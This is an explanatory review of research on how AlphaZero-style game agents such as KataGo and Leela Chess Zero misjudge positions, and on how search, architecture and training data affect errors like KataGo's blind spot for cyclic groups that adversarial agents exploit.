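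They then measured the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the true result in every legal position. This error reaches its maximum of 4 when the value head predicts a certain loss in a won position or a certain win in a lost one. They report that the error exceeded 3 in about 4% of positions and was highest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions, the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training formula allows this contradiction because it scores the two heads separately.

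Grupen and colleagues conclude that search masks such errors. It can when the winning move ends the game, because the search gets the exact result as soon as it tries that move. But the matches started from an empty board, and good play from there avoids many of the positions that the value head misjudges. Grupen and colleagues did not count the search's mistakes in every legal position, so we can't tell how much of the good result came from search correcting errors and how much from never reaching the misjudged positions.

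In larger games, they found many more errors by making a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself while always choosing the move its search ranked lowest. The agent badly misjudged 10,241 endgame positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four, with average squared errors of 2.63 and 2.36. Two changes to the training reduced these errors by about half. The agent sometimes picked its training moves using the value head alone, and it also trained on the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position whose estimated value differed most from the original's.

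### Chess endgames with three or four pieces

The largest comparison with and without search comes from chess. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases, which hold the exact result of every position with few pieces, to test Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training. The totals for the six four-piece endgames, with about 20.6 million positions, are:

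| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

A search of 400 visits reduced the strong network's mistakes by 98.5%, and in the three-piece endgames it removed them all. Searches of 800 and 1,600 visits generally helped further. This is the clearest evidence for repair in any of the games discussed here, and it covers whole classes of positions rather than a selected sample.

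Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by how many half-moves away the mate was. For drawn positions, they used the longest mate that a losing move would allow. In the queen-versus-rook endgame, the strong network made mistakes at many distances without search. With 400 visits, it made mistakes only where the mate was far away, however often the policy head was wrong at short distances.

KataGo's three-move ring traps took far more search than the four-piece chess endgames, probably because a Go position has many more legal moves. With only four pieces on the board, the right chess move seldom has a tiny prior. In the four examples that Haque and colleagues analyse in detail, the winning moves had priors between 0.07 and 0.36. In a chess position with more pieces, Zhou and Riis found that Leela missed a forced mate in five moves even after more than a million visits.

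In some endgame positions, search replaced the policy head's correct choice with a wrong one. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy head's prior was slightly higher for the pawn move (0.356) than for the king move (0.348). But the value head rated the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105, so the search chose the king move. At about 2,200 visits, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and the pawn move's average value rose sharply. Leela switched to the pawn move at 2,700 visits.

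In another position, both the policy head and the search were wrong at first. The drawing move had the higher average value for about 6,000 visits, and Leela did not play a winning move until about 12,000. Between those points, the winning move had the higher average but still had fewer visits than the drawing move.

Haque and colleagues conclude that a small search can do harm where the value head is badly wrong, but deep search eventually overcame the problem in the endgames they analysed. Haque's (2021) master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the comparison to five pieces. In summarising this work, however, Husna and Müller describe some difficult five-piece endgames as far beyond the strongest available network, even with deep search.

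### Go endgames decided by half a point

Husna and Müller tested KataGo. Late in a Go game, safe stones can divide the board into small separate fights. An exact solver can work out each fight separately and combine the results, even when the whole endgame lasts more than 60 moves. They started with 22 problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe in which White, to play, wins by half a point, so a single mistake can lose the game.

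The tests also included modified versions of these problems, with clearer borders between the fights, and two larger, easier sets. One set contains positions from perfectly played games, and the other contains parts of a large problem called C.11. The table gives the share of correct moves, averaged over five runs, for a strong KataGo network and a much smaller, weaker one.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
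|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 parts of C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Many positions in the easier sets have four to ten winning moves, while the hard problems have only one or two. On the hard problems, a short search of 100 visits helped the strong network much more than the weak one. The weak network's priors and values may have been too poor for such a short search to find better moves.

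Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily, but still solved only about 60% of the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. The set has only 22 problems, so each accounts for 4.5 percentage points and the decline may involve only a few positions. Husna and Müller take the decline as a sign that KataGo found the correct moves in several of these endgames more by chance than by evaluating the positions correctly.

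They describe KataGo choosing a winning move in the modified version of C.11 after about 1,600 visits, then switching to a losing one as the search continued. KataGo gave high winning chances to both winning and losing moves, so small changes in the averages were enough to change its choice. They report no case like the one in chess, where the raw policy was right and search made it wrong.

In another problem, C.3, only one move wins. The policy head favoured a losing move, and the search correctly lowered its value. But after 25,600 visits, almost all of them had gone to a different losing move with a low prior. The low prior therefore didn't prevent the search from switching to it, and the evaluations led the search to the wrong move.

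KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, where several moves have nearly equal value, and it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. This may be because KataGo weights a win far more heavily than an extra point. The solver can also rank moves by how much they improve the position. In the C.11 positions where one move was clearly best by this measure, the strong network without search always chose a winning move, but it chose a highest-value move only 72.8% of the time.

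Small error rates add up over a game. Playing against the solver with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions. With 100 visits, its error rate on that set was 1.7% per move. That rate would produce roughly the same share of lost wins if each game required five or six difficult decisions.

### Nim and Chomp

In Go, you can usually judge something about the whole position from part of the board. A player with a large lead on nine-tenths of the board is probably winning. Zhou and Riis looked for games in which partial evidence like this is missing, and chose Nim.

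In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Each heap's size can be written as a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Under perfect play, the player to move loses if each power appears in the sums for an even number of heaps. Otherwise, at least one move makes all these numbers even, and that move wins.

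For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, written as sums of distinct powers of two, contain five 1s, two 2s, two 4s and one 8. Removing the heap of 9 leaves four 1s, two 2s, two 4s and no 8s. This move wins because all the counts are now even.

Parity is whether a count is odd or even, and adding or removing a single counter changes it. In a position with twenty heaps that each contain one counter or none, the player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. If one heap is hidden, the other nineteen give no information about who is winning. A network normally learns by finding partial clues and gradually refining them, but here there are none. Mislabelled training games, which are common in early self-play, make parity even harder to learn.

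Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on games with five, six and seven heaps, using between 50 and 100 visits per move. They gave it a recurrent network, which processes the counters one at a time and can in theory compute parity. The value head predicted the right winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. With seven heaps, the policy head was hardly better than random.

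These value figures are worse than they look, because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. Only 384 of the five-heap game's 3,840 positions are losses, since for any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes all the counts even. A value head that predicted a win for every position would also score 90%, and more than 92% with seven heaps.

Two further experiments suggest that the difficulty is learning parity, not the size of the game. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that store each position separately, the policy on five heaps was correct about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Parity then no longer matters, and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time, which the original type of network learned within ten rounds of training.

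They also let the search run for more than four million visits on individual positions. The table shows the share of visits that went to a winning move:

| Heaps | Winning move | 1,024 visits | 65,536 visits | 4.2 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | Take 7 from the 9 | 0.09% | 0.0015% | 0.0002% |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | Take all 10 | 0.29% | 53.7% | 99.1% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | Take 7 from the 11 (one of three) | 1.66% | 0.89% | 1.15% |

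In the five-heap position, the policy head gave a prior of 97.4% to a losing move. The value head correctly rated that move as a near-certain loss, but the search still did not find the winning move, which received one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of the first 4.2 million. Its first visit must have returned a bad value, because the main alternatives all looked lost and a good value would have brought the search straight back. Both heads seem to have misjudged the winning move, and the search inherited the error.

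In the six-heap position, search repaired the error. The policy head preferred losing moves here too, but less strongly, and the winning move received about three of the first 1,024 visits but more than half of the first 65,536. In the seven-heap position, the networks gave almost no guidance because the priors were nearly equal and the values were close to zero. More search could not help until its lines reached the end of the game.

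A wrong policy head does much less harm if the value head is right. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position whose pawn moves work like a small game of Nim. The policy head gave a losing move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value head rated the winning move at 0.81 and the losing one at −0.63, and the search found the winning move within three visits.

Chomp causes similar trouble. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with every remaining square below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero on Chomp with 800 visits per move, and also on Connect Four, then scored its moves against exact solvers. The Chomp solver works backwards from the end of the game, assigning each position the smallest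 non-negative whole number not assigned to any position reachable in one move. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move, so a winning move always leaves the opponent at 0.

AlphaZero played perfectly in the sample games on square boards, which have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and AlphaZero made a mistake on the first move of every game there.

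Kong and colleagues then added a third term to the training formula, an auxiliary loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ · L_aux, with L_aux = −Σ q(a) · log p(a)

Here p(a) is the policy head's probability for move a, and q(a) divides nearly all the probability among the solver's best moves. The policy head thus learns from the solver's exact answers as well as from the search, which works as before.

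| Game | AlphaZero, full games | With auxiliary loss | AlphaZero, random positions | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 40% | 83% |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 59% | 77% |

The figures are shares of correct moves. The random samples are small, with 34 to 56 scored positions each. On the 10×11 board, the agent trained with the auxiliary loss played all 60 full games perfectly, which made it a "champion" in Zhou and Riis's terms, but it failed in 17% of random positions and so was not an "expert".

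The improvement shows that the policy head can learn good Chomp moves but didn't learn them from ordinary self-play with 800 visits. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search or test the policy head alone, so their results don't show how much the search repaired. The method also isn't a general fix, because it needs a solver.

In Connect Four, AlphaZero went on to win from 117 of 814 positions that it would have lost under perfect play. This indicates how often mistakes by both sides can put wrong results into self-play data.

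### A rare capture in life-and-death problems

In a life-and-death problem in Go, the player must work out whether a particular group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a program that searches until it has proved the answer. A small AlphaZero-style network guides the search, so the network's first estimates can be compared with the final proof. The best version solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each.

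Two problems that Shih and colleagues examined involve a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, "under the stones", or something close to it. A player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave and captures some of the opponent's stones. In the first problem, Black can live. But at one point the value head gave White 0.99, almost a certain win, and in the next position it gave Black −0.61. Both estimates favour White, which contradicts the proof.

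In the other problem, White lives by first giving up three stones. The value head rated the position after White's first move at 0.99 for Black. As the search continued, Black's average value fell to −0.95. The policy head had ranked the winning first move second, with a prior of 0.11, so the search had to overcome a wrong value but not a very low prior.

Search therefore repaired even very confident errors, but the number of nodes it needed depended on how well the program reused its results. A version that recognised only identical whole-board positions needed 522,342 nodes for the first problem and 251,137 for the second. Another version identified the part of the board that mattered to each proof and applied the result wherever the same stones appeared there. It needed 46,557 and 22,992 nodes, about eleven times fewer. This helps when a network makes the same error in many similar positions,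 because one proof can correct the evaluation of many of them. KataGo's search does not reuse proofs in this way across positions that are similar but not identical.

Shih and colleagues suggest that the value head misjudged the pattern because it was too rare in training. Their examples come only from problems that the program solved, so they can't show how often search fails on such patterns. The task also suits search better than a full game does, because the program only has to determine whether one group survives and can stop searching a line as soon as the group is permanently safe.

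### Consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero

No exact answer is available for a full chess position, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave Leela pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong. The method can't show which one, and it misses errors that affect both positions equally, such as a value head rating a doomed Go group as safe in every orientation.

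In one check, Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored boards without pawns or castling, which doesn't change the game. In another, they swapped the two players' positions. They also compared Leela's evaluations before and after a forced move, and before and after its recommended move. Evaluations run from −1 to 1, and most tests used 400 visits.

Large failures were rare. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 randomly generated boards without pawns. But in one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate.

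Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluation changed by more than each amount:

| Visits | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

The first 100 visits removed most of the large inconsistencies, and progress was slower after that. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced failures by a factor of three to about seven.

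This check probably makes deeper search look more reliable than it is. When Leela recommends a move, most of its visits have already gone through the position after that move, so the two evaluations share much of the same evidence and can agree even when both are wrong. Rotated boards need two separate searches, and the gain there was smaller. Between 400 and 1,600 visits, the share of changes above 0.25 fell from 0.6% to 0.4% for rotated and mirrored boards, compared with a fall from 0.2% to 0.06% for recommended moves. The boards without pawns are also less like the positions in Leela's ordinary games.

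Fluri and colleagues found failures more often when they looked for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards that gave the largest inconsistencies. With 1,600 visits, it found changes above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards it examined, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

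## Why the networks misjudge cyclic groups

Some of the errors in solved games had an apparent cause. Parity in Nim is hard for a network to learn, and captures "under the stones" may be too rare in training for the value head to judge them well. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks both kinds of problem contribute to its errors on rings. In his view, the network learned a way of counting liberties that fails on large rings, and self-play produces too few large rings for training to correct this flaw.

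### How a liberty count can go round in circles

The KataGo networks that lost to the cyclic attacks were convolutional. Such a network stores a few hundred numbers for each point of the board, and each layer recalculates them from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore moves one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. KataGo's strongest network of 2022 had 40 blocks with two such layers each, so information could travel about 80 points. The network also computes averages and maximums over the whole board, but these don't show which stones belong to the same group.

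Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing partial counts along connected stones. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own to the north, it passes a count of four to the west. The group's total is the stone's own liberties plus the counts arriving from all directions.

This works if the group branches like a tree, because every branch ends and each liberty's contribution can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the same contribution can reach a stone from both sides and can keep circulating.

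In an invented example, 16 stones form the edge of a five-by-five square, numbered clockwise from the top-left corner. The opponent occupies every neighbouring point except the four just outside stones 3, 7, 10 and 15, so the group has four liberties. Stone 6 has no liberties of its own, so its total is the sum of the counts from stones 5 and 7.

| Steps | Count from stone 5 | Count from stone 7 | Total for the ring | Total if the ring is broken |
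|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (half a circuit) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 (one circuit) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 (two circuits) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

In the last column, an opponent's stone replaces the bottom-left corner of the ring. The stones inside are still enclosed, because no line connects that corner to a point inside. But the remaining 15 stones now form a chain with two ends, so the count reaches four and stays there.

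The ring's total is also correct after half a circuit, but a longer ring needs more steps to reach that point, and the network runs all its layers on every position. Extra steps can make the count wrong in a ring, though not in a group with ends. To count correctly on rings of every size, the network would have to track which liberties a partial count already includes. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity.

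The networks don't misjudge small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, it appears often in ordinary games, and the network has to recognise it to find eyes.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu gives a simpler version in which the network adds up eyes as well as liberties. The network treats a group as alive if it counts two eyes, so counting the same eye twice could make a ring look permanently safe.

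KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, yet the estimate of KataGo's winning chances often stays above 99% until the move before the capture, when the ring has so few liberties left that the input must mark it. The network could make this error if it counts the ring's eye twice. But Tseng and colleagues say that a ring with an eye distinguishes one of their later attacks from the original, so something else must explain why the network gives so little weight to the marked liberties in the original attack.

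### What changes when the ring is broken

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. When he breaks the ring but preserves the other features that matter to the fight, the error disappears. Some of these edits leave the inner group surrounded, as in the example above. He also found that it makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the inner group.

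Wu posted this under an explainer whose author doubted that Wu's account was complete, because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo handles interior liberties well when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one, so the ring must be what matters.

RobertJasiek was more sceptical, asking in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) how anyone could know what the network had generalised without examining its inner workings. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" and then described two further kinds of indirect evidence.

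The network's ownership output predicts which groups will live. Wu added and removed connections, eyes and liberties to see how this prediction changed. A large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring, but not when he merely surrounded a group or changed the surrounded group in ways that didn't affect the correct result of the fight.

The other piece of evidence comes from small networks that Wu had trained years earlier, with too few layers for information to cross the board. In a long chain, the network predicted that stones near the eyes would live, but its predictions were uncertain for stones farther away. Since all the stones in a chain live or die together, this is good evidence that information about eyes spreads along a chain step by step, though it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice.

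Wu is more than 70% confident that his account is qualitatively right. Even if the details are wrong, he expects the main cause to be the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data.

The edits are strong evidence that rings matter, but weaker evidence that double counting is the reason. A network that had learned to treat any closed wall of stones as safe would also change its evaluation when someone opened the wall. Varying the size of the ring could distinguish the two explanations. If the network counts liberties repeatedly, it should inflate the total more on a ring of 20 stones than on one of 60, because a message can complete more circuits of the smaller ring in the same number of layers. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

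Two observations by Wang and colleagues don't fit the simplest version of Wu's hypothesis. KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, although a count that follows only connected stones should stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as connected if the opponent is unlikely to separate them. Also, before the adversary learned to attack rings, it beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that usually weren't rings. The network seems to misjudge large groups in general, but its errors are most severe and hardest to correct by search when the groups form rings.

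### Activations inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked at KataGo's activations, the numbers the network calculates in each layer. They prepared pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one without, by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone by a single point. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game that a team member had played against KataGo, and adapted a third from one of the adversary's games.

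The edits left the state of the game almost unchanged. In the handmade pair, the score, the liberty counts, the best next moves and the status of every group were the same on both boards. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently when run without search. This is a more carefully documented version of Wu's test, but it covers only a few positions.

In the strongest network of 2022, the activations for a ring and a broken ring were fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, they diverged sharply in two or three of its 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number per point of the board. In these channels, the numbers changed across the whole board, not only near the edited stone. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, but more faintly in the third, where the ring was alive. As a control, Wang and colleagues edited a position whose ring was already broken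 and saw nothing unusual in those channels.

They also compared nine networks from different stages of KataGo's training, including two that had been trained on cyclic positions. The networks hardly differed up to about layer 11. From around layer 21, those two differed clearly from the others, and at layer 26 the cyclic training had changed the same channels that breaking the ring changed.

Because the two comparisons match, these channels are probably involved in the error. But the networks with and without cyclic practice already differ before layer 26, so Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause. They may instead carry the result of an earlier mistake. A change across the whole board looks more like an overall evaluation of the position than a running count along a ring.

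To establish what the channels do, researchers would have to change their values directly and check whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring changes too. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a target for such interventions but report only comparisons. Researchers would also have to find the partial counts to confirm double counting. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, said in the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis that a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

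### Too few rings in the training games

Wu attributes the errors to both the architecture and the training data, but these explanations can be tested separately. If convolution is the cause, a network that doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour should judge rings correctly. If the cause is a lack of examples, any network trained on few such rings should be at risk of misjudging them.

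The evidence that rings are rare is fairly informal. Wu estimates that weak large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, based mainly on professional play, where a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. He didn't count them in KataGo's own games, but he does have one piece of indirect evidence from its training. When the developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from cyclic positions, the network's predictions shifted dramatically within two months, which suggests that such positions had been much rarer before.

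Even at a rate of 0.1%, KataGo's first 57 million training games would contain 57,000 with a ring of this kind, but many of these games don't expose the error. In what Go players call a two-headed dragon, a group that looks dead because its eyes are false lives because it forms a ring. False eyes are normally worthless because the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around them. In a ring, those stones also connect the long way round, so the eyes can be real. A network that overestimates the safety of rings therefore judges some of them correctly by accident.

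Self-play can also hide the errors that remain. Suppose a ring is doomed but both copies of KataGo evaluate it as safe. Neither has a reason to spend moves on capturing or saving it, so the game may end with the ring still on the board. The ring's owner then gets the points, and the value head learns from a result that confirms its mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent whose only opponent has the same strength and reasons in the same way may explore too little and settle on a method that fails on rings.

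### A transformer makes the same error

To test the architecture, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. The transformer divided the board into patches of two by two points, and in each of its 16 layers, every patch could draw information from every other patch, however far apart they were. The inputs and output layers stayed the same as in KataGo. Wu had said before the experiment that a transformer "could go either way".

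The transformer trained only on games played by transformers, so it couldn't have learned the error from a convolutional network's games. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics card. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays just below superhuman level with 32,768 visits per move and at superhuman level with 65,536. Against professionals, it won its one game against Yilun Yang and one of two against Ryan Li.

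The transformer also misjudged cyclic groups. Even the original adversary, which plays at a beginner's level and had trained only against convolutional KataGo networks, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the transformer, with up to 2,048 visits. After this training, the adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

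The tuned adversary's extra training took 409 days of V100 time, on top of the 2,223 that Wang and colleagues had used for the original. The result therefore shows that the transformer has the blind spot, but not that attackers can exploit it with little computation.

According to *Vision transformer*, a page of the project's website, Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand when it played at 65,536 visits. He used the same kind of attack as against KataGo and was careful to give his surrounding stones plenty of liberties. The transformer therefore had to detect the danger early to save the ring, but it failed to do so.

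Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network under the same settings. The adversary they had tuned against the transformer often beat this network too, so the attack doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers. In both networks the vulnerability appeared early in training, and further self-play made them stronger players but easier for the original adversary to beat. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which Tseng and colleagues take as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust.

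They also built a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning, but the transformer favours White until the ring is broken or the search is longer:

| Position | Visits | Transformer's estimate of White's winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ring | 512 | 79.9% |
| Ring broken by changing one stone | 512 | 1.7% |
| Complete ring | 2,048 | 6.5% |

The first two rows repeat the result of Wu's edits in a network without convolution. In the third row, four times as much search repairs the error, at least in this small position.

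The adversary still won often on 13-by-13 boards. Tseng and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the transformer misjudges rings because 16 layers are too few to analyse the whole board, since the task should then be much easier on a small board. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

They conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability, and suspect AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. Their experiment shows that a network without convolution can have this blind spot, but convolution could still contribute to KataGo's, since two kinds of network can learn different faulty methods. A transformer's patches exchange information through attention, which removes the need to pass counts from stone to stone. But the network still has to work out which stones are connected, and it learns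 to do this from games in which large rings rarely matter.

The transformer had another weakness that seems to come from its training data. Ryan Li won his first game against it after playing the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this opening, until the developers added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions, and their transformer appears to have developed the same weakness. In the second game Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the transformer won.

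### Ladders and a hybrid network

Go programs had trouble with long-range patterns before anyone attacked their cyclic groups. The best-known example is the ladder. The defender has only one move that might save the threatened stones, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. After each exchange, the same situation recurs one point further along a diagonal. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board or more of the attacker's stones, the defender loses all the stones in it. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, the defender escapes and the attacker is usually left in a very bad position.

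A beginner can follow a ladder with a finger, but a network has to relate stones at opposite ends of the board. Ladders should be easy to search because there is hardly any choice of moves, but the line can be dozens of moves long. According to Wang and colleagues, programs still misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem by using ordinary code to read ladders and giving the network the results as input. This was possible because Go players had known about ladders for centuries, whereas nobody thought to write similar code for cyclic groups.

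In a ladder, the network has to predict the end of a long sequence of moves, while in a ring it has to judge stones that are already on the board. Both tasks depend on information from distant points, so a network that handles such information better should improve at both.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested this with a hybrid called ResTNet. It alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. On a 9-by-9 board, their best hybrid won 60.8% of its games against a set of KataGo networks with equal thinking time. A purely convolutional network won 54.6%, and a pure transformer won 39.9%.

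For the full-sized board, a ten-block hybrid was compared with a ten-block convolutional network. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders predicted correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The first row comes from 24 games in which the adversary had attacked KataGo's rings. Ju and colleagues compared the networks' ownership predictions, which run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, with the correct result. A network that predicted 0 for every point, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, which means its predictions strongly favored the wrong player. The hybrid's error was much lower, at 1.07, but its predictions were still no better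 on average than predicting 0 for every point.

For the second row, the networks played the adversary from positions in these 24 games, 30 times each. The ring was already on the board, so the test measured whether a network could save the ring and win, not whether it would have avoided building one.

For ladders, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained only a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. Such an output can succeed only if the frozen part of the network already contains the relevant information. Half the ladders in the data ended in escape and half in capture, and predictions too close to the midpoint between the two counted as wrong.

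These results are the best evidence that architecture matters. The two networks were trained on the same games, so the data can't explain the difference between them. General playing strength doesn't seem to explain it either. Against the same KataGo opponents on the full-sized board, the hybrid won 60.9% of its games and the convolutional network won 53.6%, a gap of only about 50 Elo points.

However, the hybrid may lose far more than 23.9% of its games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary was trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues do not report training a new one against the hybrid. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe when it lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but a tuned version then beat it most of the time.

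The convolutional network in this experiment also weakens the case that self-play causes the error. It learned from human games, without self-play, yet it misjudged rings badly. Self-play may preserve the error, as Tseng and colleagues suspect, but a network can acquire it without self-play, and their transformer acquired it without convolution. Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a shortage of examples is the only proposed cause that fits both experiments. The architecture then seems to affect how badly the network judges the rings it does encounter.

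### KataGo's own move to transformers

KataGo's main training run has now switched architecture too. KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformers on 29 July 2026 and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They added the first transformers to the main run on 25 August and began using them for self-play. In September they reported that the networks were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

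As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of these networks on cyclic positions. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, adopted the strongest transformer in August 2026 and advertised "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but its announcement doesn't mention cyclic groups. KataGo's official ratings don't measure this either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and two networks that both misjudge cyclic groups are unlikely to attack each other's.

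An easy first test would be to give the new networks the pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues edited and check whether closing the ring still changes the evaluation. If the networks passed, the reason would still be unclear, because KataGo's training has included cyclic positions since December 2022. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, researchers would have to train the same transformer without those positions and then train a new adversary against it.

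## Whether training on blind-spot positions removes them

KataGo may misjudge rings because it has seen too few of them. Its developers have added more positions with rings to its training since December 2022, and the original adversary now loses almost every game against the newer networks. But researchers have trained new adversaries that beat those networks, mostly by attacking rings of a slightly different shape.

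### Why self-play doesn't correct the error

Self-play removes many weaknesses because each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have found most easily discovered exploits. The remaining errors are those the agent's own search misses, and both of its training targets can then preserve them.

The policy head learns to imitate the search. Suppose the move that refutes a mistake has a prior of 0.001. By the earlier estimate for KataGo's selection rule, the search first tries such a move after about 33,000 visits. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's volunteer-run training started with full searches of 1,500 visits and switched to 2,000 in March 2023. A search of that size usually gives the move no visits, so its policy target is zero and training lowers the prior further. AlphaZero-style training adds random noise to the priors, which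 sometimes earns the move a visit, but the noise applies only to the current position. If the refutation needs a second surprising move, that move still has its original low prior, and the search finds no benefit in the first.

The results of such games can also reinforce the value head's mistake. Suppose the attacker captures a doomed ring in only 2 of every 100 games, and the ring's owner wins the other 98. The owner's average result is then +0.96. A value head that predicts +0.96 fits the training data as well as any single number can, although the position's true value is −1.

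Such positions are also rare in self-play. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and varies its moves at random only in the first few turns, so it explores late positions much less than early ones.

### How a correction spreads backward

KataGo's developers break this cycle by starting some self-play games with a ring already on the board. At first they did this in 0.08% of games, using positions they had written by hand to resemble the adversary's attack. They later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. They had already used this method for the Flying Dagger opening, which KataGo used to misplay. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from special positions,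 some of them from that opening.

After the prepared position, the game continues as ordinary self-play, so KataGo has to find the right moves itself. This is easiest just before the ring is captured, where even a short search reaches the position after the capture. The search then gives the policy head a correct target, and the game result gives the value head a correct label. Once the value head evaluates these late positions correctly, a search that starts a few moves earlier can use those evaluations to reach correct results too.

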